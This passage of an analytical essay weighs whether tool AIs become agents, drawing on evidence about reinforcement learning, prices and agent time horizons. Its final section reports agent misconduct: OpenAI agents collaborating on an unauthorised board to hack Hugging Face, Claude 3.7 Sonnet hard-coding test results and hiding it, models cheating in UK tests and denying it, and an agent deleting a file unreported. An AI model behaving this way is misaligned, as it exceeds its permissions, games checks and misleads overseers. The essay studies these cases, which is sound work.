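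However, Branwen uses "action" very broadly. He counts a network's choice of which parts of a sentence to concentrate on, its choice of how long to keep computing, and an automated search for the best network design. All of these can improve a translation program that only displays translations, and under the strict definition that program is still a tool. Much of the essay's technical evidence therefore shows that flexible computation works better than rigid computation, which a defender of tool AI could accept.

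The same breadth lets Branwen reclassify Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, as a "secret agent". He assumes that Google constantly tests variations of the service on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes conditions on the roads and gives the service new data. "Secret agent" is a fair description of the company and its software together, and a useful warning about tools that millions of people obey. But Google Maps is still a tool by Karnofsky's distinction, because each driver can ignore the route.

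### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued instead that intelligence can belong to a system made of an agent and a machine without goals of its own. He compared GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, which learned mainly by prediction, to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than a champion strongwoman who can carry 300 kilograms, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can.

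In the comments, Barak said he didn't dispute the economic argument. He expected people to build agents and did not think humans must always stay in the loop. His claim was about where an agent's intelligence comes from. Training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, and developers can't get that many by having the model act and then waiting for a reward. Predicting existing text provides them readily. Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9 percent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" turned the resulting model into a useful chatbot. In a sequel on his blog, Windows on Theory (2023), he proposed computation as the unit of intelligence for models with similar designs.

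If Barak is right, a tool and an agent built on the same predictor will be about equally intelligent, and the intelligence argument becomes much weaker. But the last 0.1 percent of the computation might improve ability out of proportion to its size, by training a model to use what it has already learned.

Branwen had partly anticipated Barak. He wrote that "RL [reinforcement learning] is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch," but he thought it was the least bad way to learn to control something complex. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much reinforcement learning adds, and developers have since produced some evidence on that.

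### Prediction and reward since 2020

Language models were at first evidence for Barak's side. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, yet it could translate, summarise and write simple programs. Branwen had thought it mostly a theoretical risk that a tool built for prediction might develop dangerous plans of its own, until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent. The people who wrote its training text were pursuing goals, so a model that imitates them also learns something about pursuing goals.

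In a later forum exchange, Branwen argued that language models contain enormous agency, and said it took someone only a few weeks in 2020 to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Another participant objected that such models show no drive to change the world and do nothing more once they have answered. Both can be right, because the person who connects the model can give it a goal.

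From late 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning to train models. They gave a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programs that must pass a test, and rewarded successful attempts. This training taught OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Developers later trained models to search the web and run code in much the same way.

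Barak was right that this is a slow way to acquire information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model attempting a task at the limit of its ability might write a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the only feedback is whether it succeeded, it learns at most one bit from the attempt, whereas a model learning by prediction gets a correction at every token.

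Those few bits have been surprisingly valuable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text before reinforcement learning. His view is close to Barak's, that the other methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used some of the same figures to show what such measurements miss. The figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), show that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, are almost equally good at prediction, with a loss (a measure of error) of 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

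GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than the other three models, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137, which is 10 points above GPT-4o. Heavy reinforcement learning, by contrast, came with a gain of up to 22 points. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the later training is a light adapter.

The wider trend is similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the original index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024, a few months before o1, and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. According to a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page by a pseudonymous writer on AI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so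 only in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are hard to check. That is a serious limit, because much of what people would want an agent to do, such as managing a project, can't be checked against a known answer.

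Prediction has become important again in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads Pachocki's data as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. But Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and a colleague at the evaluator METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculate that OpenAI's prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The test material was OpenAI's own code, so part of the change might reflect more training on code.

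The best attempt to separate the two contributions is Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). Ivanov fitted an equation to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the quality of its underlying predictor. With predictor quality held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3. So about half of the progress, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, came from something other than better prediction. That includes reinforcement learning, but also other late training and giving models more time to think. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

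Barak's 99.9 percent figure is probably also out of date. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert says the full set of later training steps is becoming too resource-intensive for most researchers, much as prediction training did around the start of 2023.

This evidence supports a good part of Branwen's intelligence argument. Prediction supplies most of the knowledge, and learning from the results of actions adds a great deal of ability. But that learning takes place during training. When o3 solves a mathematics problem and displays the answer, it is still a tool, and reinforcement learning has made it a better one. A company can therefore train a model by reward and sell only its answers. This is a disadvantage when a good answer depends on searching, running programs and following up the results, because a person who had to approve each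 step would slow the work down enormously. Companies then have a reason to remove that person, which is the economic argument for agents.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument that tools become agents in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't simply choose to make a docile tool, because they grow AIs through training rather than designing their behaviour directly. Training AIs to be effective tends to make them "more driven", even if nobody intends it. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made a program pass its tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Some users said it also hid what it had done. Yudkowsky and Soares think its training had rewarded undetected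 cheating.

Unlike Branwen's economic argument, this one doesn't depend on buyers asking for more autonomy, but there is less evidence for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already working as a coding agent, with permission to edit files, when it cheated, so the example is limited evidence that a system that only displays answers would become an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares have stronger support for their point that companies are building agents deliberately, because users want them and investors are excited. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI were also promoting agents.

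## Where the two sides part, and what the record shows

Kelly and his critics both expected AI to become cheap and widespread. They disagree about whether buyers would then use it in the background, like electricity, or hand it more and more of their work. Their forecasts can now be compared with the record on prices, the breadth of the models, how companies use them, how the people who work alongside them have fared, and how agents have behaved.

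### The price of an answer

Kelly's forecast of cheap, metered AI has held up best, and the critics never disputed it. Developers sell access to their models by the token, though a token is a unit of text rather than intelligence, and tokens from better models usually cost more.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. It found that the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The Google price that Kelly quoted in his 2016 TED talk comes to $0.0006 a hit.

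Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to 1973. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. But benchmarks are only a rough guide to what customers pay for useful work. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline. Another commenter expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes the cost of failed attempts and of the person who signs off the result.

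The cost of checking answers matters for the drift toward agency. If a person earning $60 an hour spends one minute checking each answer, each check costs $1. In January 2025 that would have been about three times the cost of a 30-cent answer, and by mid-2026 it would have been 2,500 times the cost of the answer. Checking may still be worthwhile if errors are expensive, but a buyer who wants to save money has almost no other way to do it than to check less.

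Cheaper answers mean cheaper agents, since an agent is largely a model run repeatedly. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a budget that pays for one agent today will pay for 13 equally capable ones next year and 169 the year after. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated from projected shipments of memory chips that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. These figures describe what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye say that demand may not keep up.

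### Specialists and generalists

Kelly predicted that 99 percent of the AI that people dealt with by late 2024 would be narrow. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about general systems from the start. By December 2024 ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, according to Sam Altman, and the model behind it could translate, write programs and discuss a medical complaint. Kelly had expected separate products for these jobs, so he was wrong about the AI that people knowingly used.

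Kelly has a better case if indirect encounters with AI count. Spam filters, fraud checks and the programs that rank social media posts are mostly narrow, and people encounter them many times a day without noticing. Self-driving taxis also fit his description of software that can drive but not converse. But Kelly never said whether his 99 percent referred to products, encounters or hours of use, so nobody can settle the version of the forecast that counts indirect encounters.

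Kelly's prediction that AI would replace search as Google's main product by 2024 failed, at least by revenue. Search advertising still brought in more than half of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that year.

Kelly did better with his forecast that two or three large, general-purpose AIs would dominate. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index of abilities, according to its *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few companies can afford to spend that much. But this evidence supports his forecast only loosely, because rankings and spending don't measure market share.

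Kelly's reason for expecting only a few leaders, that latecomers could never catch up with the AI that had the most users, looks wrong. Anthropic, founded in 2021, caught up with OpenAI even though ChatGPT had far more users. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leaders by a year or less. The high cost of staying in front explains the small number of leaders better than an early lead in users does.

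### From answers to actions

Karnofsky considered tools the natural default, and Branwen expected buyers to prefer agents. At the end of 2025, Karnofsky's view still looked reasonable for most office work. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reviewed Altman's forecast for that year and a similar one from OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, who had expected ChatGPT to fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Newport reported that ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He wrote that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could already handle multi-step programming jobs, but he saw no equivalent for other kinds of work.

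Software agents have improved a great deal since then. METR tracks them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds where a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times crosses 50 percent. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

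A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that its results are reliable. The model may also finish such a task in much less than 27 hours.

The exact number is rather uncertain. METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that few of the test tasks were that long, and that METR had guessed how long many of those would take a human. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate.

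After studying 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, concluded that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but models have since kept up a rapid pace on harder tasks.

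The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR added some that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A horizon measures ability, so company records are better evidence of how much companies let agents do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen,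 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, so low prices per answer have not kept total spending low.

These figures are far from METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared them at a stricter standard, the length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. A projection from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. The gap is still 33-fold when the same models are compared. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite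 end, which real research often lacks.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of a job that a company can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence against the claim that tools are becoming agents, because OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot of work despite the failures. They can test most of the results and easily try again.

Newport was right about 2025, and his exception for programming now also covers a good part of AI research. His doubts about other work have held up fairly well. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Suppliers have moved from selling answers to selling actions, as Branwen expected. Customers have adopted AI agents fastest where they can check the result, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that unreliability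 slows adoption.

### What happened to the centaurs

Kelly hoped that people would remain partners with machines, and his best evidence was the 2014 Freestyle Battle, a chess tournament open to humans, engines and mixed teams. The mixed teams, or centaurs, won 53 games and the pure engines won 42. This lead is small enough that a split at least as uneven would occur about 30 percent of the time if each win were equally likely to go to either group. The totals also don't show how many centaurs and engines took part. Intagrand, which Kelly cited as the top centaur, was a team of people and several chess programs, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra software.

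*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a less hopeful account. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, even players who were not grandmasters could take part by mostly choosing among the engines' suggestions. From about 2007, Branwen writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Eventually, people mainly prepared openings for the engine. Kelly's result doesn't contradict this, because a team can gain from good preparation and several engines even if its human players rarely improve a move.

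Later play supports Branwen. The international correspondence chess federation allows players to consult engines, and nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws. A person with an engine can seldom find a way to beat another person with an engine.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a human partner may add unusually little there. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) makes a broader comparison, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. But the pattern suggests that people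 should still help with work such as METR's philosophical arguments, where they outscored models in November 2026.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its own research. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide when to scale up, stop or release a system. They have real control, but unlike the human in a centaur chess team, who could overrule any move, a researcher running several agents can't follow every step each one takes. People still make the decisions at the start and end of the work, but they leave many of those in between to the agents.

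### How the agents behaved

The distinction matters to critics because an agent can do harm that a tool can't do by itself. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they achieved things together that none could have managed alone.

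Some news reports said the agents were looking for the test answers, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Either way, they pursued a good result by means no one had approved, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had warned about. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

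This incident is the critics' strongest example. A program that only displays text would have needed a person to carry out the steps. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so their task already called for breaking into computers, and we can't tell from one incident how often agents misbehave.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to solve cybersecurity problems within set rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment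 report"; 茄子, 2026). The institute thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers had trained a model, not only on how capable it was.

The security company Gray Swan found a much wider range in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks and gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

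All 20 models were agents in the same scenarios, so agency alone can't explain a nearly 80-fold difference in cheating rates. The developer alone can't explain it either, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training is a likely cause, as the UK institute suggested, and this counts against any claim that reinforcement learning makes all agents cheat to a similar degree. But training can also make models behave worse. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") mentions an August Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

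The spread is still consistent with a weaker claim, that giving a system the power to act adds a risk which good training reduces but doesn't remove. Gray Swan's results can't measure that added risk, because they include no comparison with models that only give advice. They do show that even the best agent cheats occasionally, at a rate of 0.8 percent. Runs get cheaper every month, and at that rate a million similar runs would include about 8,000 with cheating.
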